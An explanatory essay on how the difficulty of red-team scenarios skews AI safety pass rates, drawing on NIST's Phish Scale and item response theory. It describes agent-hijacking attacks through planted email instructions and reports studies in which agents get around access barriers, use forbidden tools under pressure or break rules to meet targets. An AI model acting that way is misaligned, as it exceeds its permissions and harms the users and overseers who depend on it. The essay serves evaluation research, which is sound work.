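# Setting and reporting the difficulty of red-team scenarios in AI safety evaluations

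## Why a pass rate means little without the difficulty of the test

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to learn how it fails before someone hostile finds out. AI developers and government testing bodies now routinely do this to language models. They usually publish the result as the percentage of cases in which the model behaved safely. That percentage depends on how hard the cases were as well as on the model, so whoever picks the cases can change it a lot without changing the model.

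### Scenarios, judges and rates

A red-team scenario is a test case built to tempt, trick or pressure a model into unsafe behaviour. The simplest kind is a harmful request. For example, a user might ask for help making a phishing website, a fake login page that collects other people's passwords, and the safe response is to decline.

Other scenarios target agents, meaning models that act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The agent should write the summary and ignore that instruction. This kind of attack is called agent hijacking, and it is the subject of *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

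A scenario can also have no attacker. For example, an agent might have to finish a sales report by five o'clock when the folder it needs returns an "access denied" error and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file. The test is whether the agent stops to ask or uses the login. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, includes a test of this general sort. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

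A judge decides whether each response counts as safe. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that searches the response for set phrases, or another model. The pass rate is the share of scenarios in which the model behaves safely. Many publications instead give the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack goals that the judge considers achieved. With one attempt per scenario and the same judge, the ASR is one minus the pass rate.

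When an attacker can make more than one attempt at each goal, the share of goals achieved can differ from the share of attacks that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate counts goals and not attacks. If an attacker tries 25 wordings of the phishing-website request and one works, the goal is counted as achieved even though only 4% of the attacks succeeded.

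Judges also make mistakes, and the kinds of mistakes can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46% on average, because the judge tends to raise false alarms about the first system and miss successful attacks on the second. Everything below assumes a good judge, though that assumption is often unsafe in actual evaluations.

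Difficulty is how hard it is for the person or model being tested to respond safely to a scenario. The one being tested is the defender, so a hard scenario is one where the attacker does well. Difficulty depends on both the scenario and the defender, so one model may fail a scenario that another handles easily.

### What difficulty is not

How often a model fails a test is separate from how severe the failure would be. CAISI's hijacking tests show how widely severity and difficulty can differ. The testers tried five malicious tasks on one agent. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient, and the most severe was emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. Averaged over the five tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time. That average includes stealing a large amount of data, which seldom worked, and running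 a malicious script, which often worked, though both would be very harmful. A reader who sees only the 57% can't tell which kind of failure produced it. OpenAI's 64% calls for the same caution because that test mostly covers low-stakes situations, so the figure looks more alarming than most of the behaviour behind it.

A scenario's difficulty doesn't show that it is realistic. A scenario can be hard because it resembles a clever real attack, because it is confusing, or because the tester allowed too few steps. In *VAST* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI agents on their skill as attackers, three models attempted the tasks with little guidance and succeeded in 12 of 90 runs. With a full guide to communicating with the target system, they succeeded in 76 of 90. Most of the difficulty therefore came from working out the protocol, and a low score on the unguided version could reflect trouble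 with the protocol as well as trouble exploiting a flaw. *VAST* accordingly warns against treating low success on its hardest tier as evidence of realism.

The reverse also happens. OpenAI built one of its main test sets from challenging examples of real user conversations, selecting cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Each conversation can be realistic even though the set as a whole does not resemble typical use. OpenAI describes the set as "deliberately created to be difficult", and the error rates do not represent average traffic. A reader can tell from this caveat that the error rates are higher than they would be in average traffic, but not by how much.

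Sometimes a test appears difficult only because harmless prompts are labelled harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which models complied between 31% and 52% of the time without any trickery. Some of the prompts asked for help such as tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers those does nothing wrong but still gets a lower score.

### Two models, two test sets

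Suppose, for now, that everyone agrees on which scenarios are easy and which are hard. Model A passes 95% of easy scenarios and 60% of hard ones. Model B passes 97% and 70%, so it is safer on both.

Suppose different teams test A and B. A's team uses a set that is 90% easy, so A scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. B's team uses a harder set that is only 40% easy, so B scores 0.4 × 97 + 0.6 × 70 = 80.8%.

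| | Easy scenarios | Hard scenarios | Easy share of its own test set | Score on its own set | Score on a half-and-half set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 90% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Model B | 97% | 70% | 40% | 80.8% | 83.5% |

On the published scores, A looks safer by more than ten points, but if both models were tested on the same half-and-half mix, B would lead by six. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it can happen without anyone cheating. Running ten times as many scenarios in the same proportions would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading gap.

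A can outscore B without an extreme difference between their sets. If *e* is the share of easy scenarios in a set, A's score is 60 + 35*e* and B's is 70 + 27*e*. When both models face the same *e*, B leads by 10 − 8*e* points, which is positive for every possible mix. But if B's set stays at 40% easy, A overtakes B once A's own set is more than about 59% easy. Two teams' sets could easily differ that much by accident, especially if neither team can measure the mix.

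In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with hand-written attacks on multi-step browser tasks, and none of the 140 attempts succeeded. On a companion benchmark for coding agents, hand-written attacks succeeded against the same models up to 100% of the time. The two benchmarks differ in the kind of work as well as in difficulty, and Saban thinks developers have hardened their models for the browser in particular. Whatever the reason, a buyer who saw only the browser result would greatly underestimate how vulnerable the same models are as coding agents.

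CAISI tested the same model on the same kind of work and changed only the attacks. The strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks. The model dates from October 2024, so the figures are old, but they still show how much a measured success rate can depend on the attacks used.

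Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the way testers try to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who attacks, with what goals and resources, and what counts as success) and the way testers sample. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

Giving every model the same test removes the reversal, but difficulty still matters because a shared test can be too easy or too hard to separate the models. On an all-easy set, A and B differ by two points, and with 100 independent scenarios per model the sampling error on that difference is nearly three points, so the safer model would often score lower by luck. A test this easy is usually called saturated. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) documents a test in roughly this condition,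 a set of red-team prompts from Anthropic on which 67 of 77 models score above 95%.

Making every scenario extremely hard does not solve the problem either. Kaur considers an attack procedure that draws harmful output 90% of the time from both unsafe models and acceptably safe ones. Its result gives the tester no information about which kind of model they have. If the rates were 90% for unsafe models and 10% for acceptably safe ones, a single failed attack would be substantial evidence of safety. For Kaur, the gap between the two rates matters, and an attack success rate alone does not show it.

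### What phishing tests have to do with it

Organisations have already faced a version of this problem when testing people rather than models. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and record the click rate, which is the share of staff who click the link or open the attachment. Security teams use the results partly to train staff and partly to assess the organisation's security risk, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in a guide for people who run these exercises (NIST, 2023).

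For years, organisations judged phishing training mainly by the click rate, the share of staff who clicked on a link in a simulated phishing email. Security chiefs expected it to fall as training went on, and had trouble justifying the budget when it stayed high or varied. In *A Phish Scale*, the NIST researchers Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) argued that a low rate might only mean that the emails were too easy, had little to do with most people's jobs, or repeated an earlier exercise. A low rate could also give an organisation false confidence, while a high rate might mean that the email was more convincing than earlier ones. A NIST presentation lists ten click rates ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%, and differences in staff vigilance alone are unlikely to explain a fifteenfold range.

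Phishing tests closely parallel model tests. The email corresponds to the scenario, a click to a failure, and the security chief who wants a lower click rate to the developer who wants a higher pass rate. Either could get the result they want by making the test easier. Phishing also shows that difficulty depends on who is taking the test. Steves and colleagues give the example of a fake unpaid invoice, which employees with no invoicing duties tend to recognize as suspicious, while those whose job is to pay invoices tend to overlook the same signs.

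A phishing click rate averages many people's responses to one email, whereas a pass rate averages one model's results over many scenarios. A click rate therefore describes how that workforce responded to that email, and difficulty becomes a problem when someone compares the rates from successive emails and calls the result a trend. With models, the problem is already present in a single score, because the score depends on how difficult the scenarios were.

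The comparison with phishing exercises is limited because an employee can meet a given email for the first time only once, whereas a tester or an attacker can run a fresh copy of a model on the same scenario as often as their budget allows. When CAISI repeated each of its five hijacking tasks 25 times and counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A developer can also retrain the model on the scenarios it failed. Those scenarios then become easy for every copy at once, and passing them may show little about how the model handles similar ones. OpenAI guards against this in part by including attacks from a source it kept out of training and by writing some tests only after training had finished. Staff also learn from phishing exercises, but they don't all improve at once. Evidence from phishing is therefore a better guide to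 how difficulty distorts a rate than to how long a scenario stays difficult.

### Four views of how to fix difficulty

In the two-model example, everyone already knew which scenarios were hard. In practice, someone has to establish that, and there are four main views on how to do it.

The Phish Scale, developed by Steves and colleagues, rates the difficulty of a phishing email before it is sent, based on the signs that it is fake and how well its story fits the recipients. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the responses of up to 192 models to estimate how hard each item is and how safe each model is on a common scale, even when the models have answered different items. Difficulty can also be measured by how many attempts, or how much time or money, an attacker needs to succeed. OpenAI does this to a small extent when it reports how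 well a model resists attack as the attacker is allowed more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues would define the threat model before anyone computes a success rate, because two rates based on different attackers or different definitions of success may not measure the same thing.

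## Rating difficulty before the test: the NIST Phish Scale

Rating scenarios in advance doesn't require test results, so it is most useful for new scenarios, which have none. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, instead measured the difficulty of its 21 scenarios by running each one 50 times with the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine. This took 1,050 runs, and adding a scenario or changing the model requires more.

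Rating an email's difficulty in advance also avoids a circular argument. Suppose 30% of staff click on a fake phishing email. If the click rate is the only evidence that the email was hard, a security chief can't use the email's difficulty to explain the click rate, because careless staff might have clicked on an easy email just as often. A rating based on the email itself provides separate evidence of its difficulty.

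The rating can also show why an email is hard. One email may fool people because it contains no visible mistakes, and another because it arrives when they are expecting a message like it. Both might draw a 20% click rate, but the security team would need to teach different things. Steves and colleagues also saw ratings as a way for a team to adapt its training to the real phishing emails that reach its organisation, without sending those emails to staff to see who clicks.

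### How NIST came to build the scale

In 2019, Steves and colleagues acknowledged that they could partly infer a phishing email's difficulty from its click rate, but they wanted a way to rate difficulty before sending the email. Security chiefs they consulted said such a method would be useful.

The Phish Scale builds on an earlier NIST study of four and a half years of phishing exercises, which found that people's work affects which signs they notice, as with the fake invoice. The scale therefore combines a count of cues (features that may give an email away as a phish) with a measure of premise alignment (how closely the email's story fits the recipients' work and circumstances).

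In the 2019 version, a rater judged alignment as a whole to be high, medium or low. Steves and colleagues listed the lack of a formula among the scale's limitations, and their 2020 version scored five separate elements numerically. According to *The Phish Scale*, NIST's announcement of the 2020 version, all the data behind that version came from NIST, and the researchers were looking for data from other organisations.

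The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out the whole procedure for practitioners and adds a worksheet. It is still the newest publication about the scale on NIST's *Phishing* project page, which NIST updated in July 2026.

### Scoring an email

The rater starts by counting cues. Dawkins and Jacobs list 23 of them in five types. Two are errors, such as misspellings, and four are technical, such as link text that hides the real address. Four concern appearance, such as an outdated logo. Seven concern language and content, including urgency, threats and generic greetings. Six are common tactics, such as an offer that is too good to be true or a sender who poses as a colleague.

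For most cues the rater counts every instance, so three spelling mistakes and two grammatical ones add five to the total. One feature can also count as two cues. For example, a link that misspells NIST's address and leads somewhere else is both a spelling error and a disguised link. A total of 1 to 8 cues is "few", 9 to 14 is "some", and 15 or more is "many". An email with more cues is easier to recognize as phishing because the recipient has more chances to notice something wrong.

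The rater then gives each of five alignment elements a score of 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Suppose a fake email tells a finance department that a payment to a supplier has failed and asks staff to log in and fix it. The rater finds ten cues and scores the elements like this:

| Element | What the rater considers in this case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mimics a workplace process | Payment notices usually arrive by email | 6 |
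| 2. Has workplace relevance | Most of the department handles payments | 6 |
| 3. Fits other situations or events | The quarter is about to end | 4 |
| 4. Causes concern about not clicking | The supplier might stop deliveries | 4 |
| 5. Earlier training or warnings | Staff have had some relevant training | 4 |

The rater adds the scores for the first four elements, which make the email harder to detect, and subtracts the score for element 5, training, which makes it easier to detect. Here the alignment is 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 16. The result can range from −8 to 32. Alignment is weak at 10 or below, medium from 11 to 17, and strong at 18 or above.

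The cue count and the alignment together give the rating:

| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues (1–8) | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues (9–14) | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues (15 or more) | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

The table leans towards the difficult end because Steves and colleagues thought alignment had a stronger influence than cues. They avoided the label "easy" because almost any story will fit at least a few recipients, who may find the email hard to detect.

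### How far one judgement can move the rating

With ten cues and an alignment of 16, the payment email is rated moderately difficult. If a second rater thinks the staff's training was less relevant and scores it 2 instead of 4, the alignment rises to 18, which is strong, and the same email sent to the same staff is rated very difficult.

This could change how the staff are judged. Steves and colleagues provisionally expected click rates of roughly 9 to 20% for moderately difficult emails and above 20% for very difficult ones. If 15% of the department clicked, it did about as well as expected if the email was rated moderately difficult, but better than expected if it was rated very difficult.

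The example's total is next to a cut-off, but that isn't unusual for an email of medium alignment. All the element scores are even, so the only totals in the medium band are 12, 14 and 16. At 12 or 16, changing one element's score by a single step can move the email out of the band.

Small disagreements between two raters can also produce very different difficulty ratings. If one rater scores the five elements 4, 4, 4, 2 and 4, the alignment is 10, which is weak. If the other scores them 6, 6, 4, 4 and 2, it is 18, which is strong. They differ by one step on four elements and agree on the third. For an email with ten cues, the first rater's scores would give a rating of moderately to least difficult, and the second's would give very difficult.

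The training score is particularly open to dispute because the guide contains two different standards for it. In their description of the element, Dawkins and Jacobs give a high score to an organisation with a robust, long-running phishing training programme. In their scoring criteria, they tell the rater to look for targeted training that would help staff see through this particular premise, and they warn that people find it hard to transfer such learning. A department with years of general training but nothing on fake payment notices might score 8 by the first standard and 2 by the second. The payment email's alignment would then be 12 by the first standard and 18 by the second.

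Subtracting training also makes it harder to measure whether training works, which many security chiefs want to know. Suppose an organisation with no training sends an email whose alignment is 18. After a year of intensive training it sends the same email again, and the rater now scores element 5 at 8, which lowers the alignment from 18 (strong) to 10 (weak). If fewer people click the second time, a chief who adjusts for difficulty may conclude that the email had become easier to spot and that the training achieved nothing. The rater would do better to leave element 5 out when comparing results before and after training.

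### Cues that help the attacker

The scale counts "Mimics a work or business process" in both of its parts, with opposite effects. As one of the 23 cues, it makes the email easier to detect, but it also appears, in almost the same words, as element 1 of premise alignment, where it makes the email harder to detect.

The second effect is usually larger, because the cue adds only one to the count while element 1 can add eight points to the alignment. But the overlap can also lower an email's difficulty rating when the email becomes more convincing. For example, an email with eight cues and an alignment of 12 is rated very difficult. If the sender rewrites it as a voicemail notice of the kind the organisation really uses, it gains a ninth cue and moves from "few" cues to "some". The score on element 1 rises from 2 to 6, which raises the alignment to 16, but that is still in the medium band. The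 email is therefore rated only moderately difficult.

The problem goes beyond this one cue, because every cue counts towards an easier rating, including those that persuade people to click. Dawkins and Jacobs define a cue as something that either alerts the recipient or compels them to click. Steves and colleagues arranged the five types of cue roughly from those that tend to arouse suspicion, starting with errors, to those that tend to persuade, ending with common tactics. They described urgency as more of a "hook enhancer" than a red flag, because time pressure discourages careful thought.

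Adding a threat to a phishing email can lower its difficulty rating on the Phish Scale. An email in one of NIST's own exercises accused staff of visiting forbidden websites and threatened disciplinary action. It had 14 cues and strong alignment, so it was rated very difficult, and more than 40% of recipients clicked. One more threat would have raised the count to 15 cues and lowered the rating to moderately difficult.

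Each cue also counts equally, however hard it is to notice. One fake order confirmation contained the typo "in in" in small grey type. Steves and colleagues noted that users would find this mistake very hard to spot, and that they had examined the emails much more closely than most people would. They expected to add weights for how noticeable each cue is, but one employee may notice a cue that another misses. The 2023 guide still has no weights.

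The cue bands also depend partly on test results. Steves and colleagues used click rates from seven NIST exercises to help decide where "few" ended and "many" began, and the guide keeps the same cut-offs. A rater can score a new email without any response data, but an organisation whose staff or emails differ a lot from NIST's may need different cut-offs. Dawkins and Jacobs advise organisations to customise the method, though their ratings will be harder to compare if each one does so differently.

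Even so, counting cues is probably the more repeatable half of the procedure. In *Phishing Codebook* (2024), two people independently labelled features of the same 50 phishing emails. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect; it was 0.96 for threatening language and 0.80 for urgency. The researchers chose features that were easy to spot and used their own list, not NIST's, so Phish Scale raters may agree less.

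Parts of the NIST guide would also make agreement harder. The scoring criteria refer to a "potentially dangerous attachment", while the appendix includes any attachment, even an image. The main list has a single cue for a generic greeting, but the worksheet asks separately about a missing greeting and missing personalisation, so an email with neither could gain one cue or two. Such differences are small, but a single cue can change the category of an email near a cut-off.

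### What practitioners made of it

In *How to Scale a Phish*, Dawkins and Jacobs reported how people who run phishing exercises used the scale in 2022. Each participant rated one email from their own organisation's exercises before seeing the results, then filled in a survey after the exercise. The researchers recruited people they already knew, and only five completed the study. Three worked for the US government, one for a government contractor and one in private industry.

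Most of them found it easy to count cues, but alignment was harder to rate. Two of the five found it difficult to score the elements, and two found it difficult or very difficult to put the result into a category. Participants had trouble telling element 1, imitation of a workplace process, from element 2, workplace relevance. One could not see a substantial difference between the scores for the first three elements. A rater who can't separate those elements may score all three from one overall impression of the email, so a generous impression could add 24 points instead of 8.

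Four of the five participants nevertheless found the scale useful or very useful. This suggests that practitioners are willing to use it, though the sample is too small for the 80% figure to be reliable. The study also can't show whether raters agree, because each participant scored a different exercise.

Two participants had sent their emails to between 10,000 and 29,999 people and rated them very difficult. The one with a click rate of 3.40% thought the result did not match the rating, while the one with a rate of 7.43% thought it did. Both rates were far below the 20% that Steves and colleagues had in mind for such emails.

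Audience size may be part of the explanation. In a large organisation, one alignment score has to cover people with very different jobs. When a story closely fits a small group and nobody else, Dawkins and Jacobs tell the rater to give it a middling score for workplace relevance. A story that fits everyone moderately well would get the same score, though the two emails could easily draw different click rates.

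### AI scenarios with difficulty built in

Testers of AI models can write scenarios to a chosen difficulty instead of rating them afterward. One common approach is to keep the task the same and increase the pressure on the model, for example by setting an earlier deadline or having a more senior person make the demand.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did this in great detail. In each scenario, an agent has a job to finish and two tools that are supposed to be able to finish it. One is safe. The other is forbidden, and the agent's instructions explain the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Only using the forbidden tool counts as a failure.

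The researchers defined six kinds of pressure, including time, money and threats to replace the agent. They divided each kind into five components and wrote eleven levels for every component. For a deadline, level 1 is more than six months away and level 9 is less than an hour away. A fixed table combines the components into twelve messages of increasing pressure. The senders also become more senior, from automated notifications to top executives and board members. As with the Phish Scale, anyone can see in advance which version should be harder and why.

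Across twelve models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% by the end of the twelve messages. Every model failed more often under pressure, with increases from 8 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini to 74 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

These totals don't show that each message is harder to resist than the one before. The agent receives the messages in a single conversation, and the run ends the first time it uses the forbidden tool. The final score counts a failure at any point, so the failure rate can't fall as the conversation continues. An agent with the same 5% chance of failing at every level would have a failure rate of 5% at level zero and 49% by level twelve.

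OpenAI's GPT-4o comes close to this pattern. It failed in 4.7% of scenarios without pressure, and a constant 4.7% chance at each of the thirteen levels would give a total of 46.5%. The actual total was 46.1%. The match may be a coincidence. The messages probably mattered, because more than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after one, but twelve equally strong messages could have led to the same total. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, a constant chance at its starting rate of 3.7% would give a total of about 39%, half of the 77.8% that Sehwag and colleagues measured.

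The higher levels also added little for many models. Among runs that ended in failure, the average failure came at level 2.5 out of 12, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly reached its maximum failure rate by level 4. The 12 levels were clearly not equal steps in difficulty.

The pressure levels also left out the forbidden tool's name, which mattered more than pressure for some models. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings about it, o4-mini's failure rate under full pressure rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. All twelve pressure messages together had added only 8 points. A difficulty rating based on pressure would have been the same for both versions.

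*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) uses a simpler set of levels for office agents. It compares runs with zero, one, three or six messages of pressure from a manager. None of the messages gives the agent permission to break a rule. This matters because apparent permission may change which response is correct. The scenario would then be a different test, and a higher failure rate would not show that it was harder.

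A tester can separate the effect of rising pressure from that of repetition by running a second agent for just as long at constant pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) includes this control in its tests of agents that make economic decisions, such as managing investments or setting wages. One agent worked through 30 periods with a rising performance target, while a matched agent kept its original target throughout. Some agents that followed the rules at first began to break them as their targets rose.

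Using fewer than twelve difficulty levels may be safer. *MemeEconomy* (2026) has two conditions, normal and "desperation". Misconduct was more common under desperation in all ten models tested, by 14.8 percentage points on average. Although the increase varied from about 7 to 26 points, the label "harder" was correct for every model.

Even a coarse difficulty ranking can fail when scenarios differ in the kind of pressure as well as the amount. Ling and colleagues tested the same decisions in three versions. In one, the agent had only a performance target. In another, the user explicitly asked it to break a rule, and in the third, someone else, such as a manager or client, pushed it to do so. Five of the eight models broke the rules clearly less often in the target-only version than in the other two. GLM-5, the safest model overall, broke them most often in that version, at 10.1% compared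 with less than 8% in each of the others.

The order of difficulty could also reverse within a single type of decision. In cases about limits on risky investments, none of the eight models exceeded the limit when the user asked them to. When given only a target for returns, two of them exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their actions. A designer who had ranked the explicit request as harder, which it was for most of the models overall, would have badly misjudged these cases.

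## Estimating difficulty from the responses of many models

People who write scenarios are often wrong about which ones are hard. A designer could easily have misjudged the renamed forbidden tool or the investment limits, but the models' responses showed how hard they were. The main reason to base difficulty on results is that a failure rate reflects everything that makes a scenario hard, including causes nobody thought to rate.

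Results from many models can partly separate a scenario's difficulty from a model's ability, whereas a click rate from one workforce can't show whether a phishing email was hard to spot or the staff were careless. If 90 of 100 models fail a scenario but pass most of the others, the scenario is probably hard, and a tester can use the other 99 models' results to interpret any one model's failure. Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method that makes this comparison for every scenario and every model at once. It comes from human testing, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mention in a blog post that graduate admissions exams such as the GRE use it.

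### The two-parameter model

In IRT, each prompt or scenario is an item, and each test-taker has an ability, written θ (theta). On a safety test, the judge marks a response "correct" when it is safe, so θ is a model's tendency to respond safely to items like those on the test. A high θ needn't reflect skill, since a program that refused every request would have an extremely high θ on a set of harmful requests.

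Let P be the probability that a test-taker passes an item. P can't rise in a straight line with θ, because it would eventually go above 1 or below 0. The odds of passing, P/(1 − P), can be any positive number, and the logarithm of the odds can be any number at all. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, therefore assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

Solving for P gives

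P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of passing. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates test-takers just below that point from those just above it. Each extra unit of θ multiplies the odds of passing by e^a. If a is close to zero, safer and less safe models pass about equally often, and a tester learns almost nothing from the item.

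Suppose two items both have a = 1.5. One is hard, with b = 1, and the other is easy, with b = −2.

| | Pass rate at θ = 0 | Pass rate at θ = 1 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item (b = 1) | 18% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Easy item (b = −2) | 95% | 99% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A model at θ = 0 would score about 18% on a test made up of items like the hard one and 95% on a test made up of items like the easy one, but its θ would be the same. IRT can therefore allow a fair comparison of Model A and Model B, whose teams used different mixes of scenarios, but only if both teams' items have been placed on the same scale, for example by giving both sets to some of the same models.

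As Takayama and Shimizu (2026) note in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, shifting every θ and every b by the same amount changes none of the probabilities, so the analyst has to choose the scale's zero and unit. A common choice gives the tested models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with a θ of 1 is then one standard deviation safer than the average of that pool, but not necessarily safe enough to release.

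### From responses to abilities

At the start, the analyst knows only which model passed which item. Takayama and Shimizu begin with rough guesses, hold the item values fixed, and find the model abilities that best fit the responses. They then hold the abilities fixed, find better item values, and repeat until the estimates settle. Other procedures differ, but all of them infer difficulty and ability from the same responses.

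A pass on an item with high discrimination raises the best-fitting θ more than a pass on an item with low discrimination. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different abilities, as *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories behind AI evaluations, points out. For example, on a test with two items of difficulty 0, one with a = 2 and one with a = 0.5, a model that passes only the first gets a θ of about 0.86, and a model that passes only the second gets about −0.86.

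These weights don't depend on how harmful a failure would be. Anyone who reports θ as a safety score therefore accepts that an item will count for very little if models' responses to it don't follow their general tendency, even if a failure on it would help a person build a weapon.

The weighting seldom changes the ranking of the models much. *GIM* (2026), a test that mixes several kinds of reasoning, found a correlation of about 0.986 between ability and the raw average score. The benefit is that an analyst can compare models that answered different items, handle missing responses, and find saturated items to retire.

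### Why easy items waste effort

The last two columns of the table give each item's information, which measures how much one response narrows down θ. A response is informative if P changes quickly with θ and if chance doesn't swamp the change. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), and the variance of a single pass or fail is P(1 − P). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives

information = a²P(1 − P)

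An item's information is largest when P is 50%. At θ = 0, the hard item provides 0.34 and the easy one 0.10. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is about one over the square root of the total. To reach a standard error of 0.3 for a model at θ = 0, a tester would need about 33 items like the hard one or 109 like the easy one. For a safer model at θ = 1, the tester would need about 20 or 450.

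Easy items do carry information, but about less safe models. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a method for scoring open-ended answers, shows that a 2PL item's information, added up over the whole ability scale, equals a. Both items in the example therefore have the same total, 1.5, but the easy one concentrates it around θ = −2, which is no use to a developer with a fairly safe model.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks. They argue that the 2PL can still separate models on a saturated test. Among the 67 models that scored above 95% on the Anthropic red-team prompts, ability estimates (θ) ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and models with pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could be nearly five units apart.

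Much of that apparent gain in resolution comes from the change of scale. On 1,000 prompts, those pass rates correspond to 43 failures and one failure, a difference already clear from the raw counts. Near the ceiling, each halving of the failure rate raises θ by roughly the same amount, about 0.7 units if a is 1. The formula stretches the top of the scale, but telling the best models apart reliably still requires hard items. If a model has failed one prompt in 1,000, a second failure would noticeably lower its θ.

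### Do all items separate models equally well?

*CWE-bench* (2026), a set of software security tasks for AI agents, uses the Rasch model, a simpler version of IRT that gives every item the same discrimination. Every agent attempted each of 250 tasks four times, so the estimated abilities rank the agents in the same order as their pass rates. The fit adds a common scale for tasks and agents. On that scale, the difficulty of 66 tasks was above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that its estimated chance of passing each one was below 50%.

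Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether this simplification suits safety benchmarks. They collected one response per item from each of up to 192 models on eight benchmarks totaling 5,255 items. Five of the benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of harmful requests. The other three cover harmless requests that look harmful, health questions where the harm depends on context, and truthfulness. The researchers dropped items with no usable responses and items on which every model got the same result, leaving 5,067, and fitted each benchmark separately.

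The Rasch model fitted all eight benchmarks badly. Estimated discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and a standard statistical test rejected equal discrimination on all of them. The 2PL also had a better AIC, which trades goodness of fit against the number of parameters, on every benchmark.

BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, favored equal discrimination on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, since the 2PL needs between 200 and 1,300 additional parameters per benchmark. They are probably right that the items differ in discrimination, but the BIC result also suggests that about 170 models may be too few to estimate how much each item differs.

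They also tried a version with a minimum pass rate that even the least safe model would reach. On multiple-choice exams, such a minimum accounts for lucky guesses. This version improved AIC only on HarmBench, possibly because the judge there wrongly passed responses on some items.

### Too few models for the number of items

An exam for people may have thousands of test-takers, but here each item had fewer than 200 responses. With so few, some estimates diverge. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimate of *a* grows without limit. If nearly every model passes, the estimate of *b* can fall without limit.

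Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting the models into two random halves and fitting the 2PL to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same items in the other. Those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, so most of their apparent discrimination was due to chance.

The researchers then added priors, which are starting assumptions about plausible values. A prior pulls an extreme estimate towards the ordinary range unless the responses strongly support it. With priors, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This is a big improvement, and the loss should be smaller when the whole pool is used. Even so, a tester who selects the items with the highest estimated discrimination should expect them to discriminate somewhat less than estimated.

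Adding models would reduce the error in the item values, but slowly. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its responses but doesn't add a test-taker. Related models may not count as full additions either, because the usual error estimates assume that test-takers are independent. Of the 192 models, 88 came from four developers (Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google).

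The difficulty of some items stays unclear however many models respond. Takayama and Shimizu analysed more than 6,500 model entries on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of its 270 high school mathematics questions. The difficulty of such an item is practically meaningless because the pass rate doesn't depend on ability. If every model passes about 30% of the time, no level of ability gives a pass rate of 50%.

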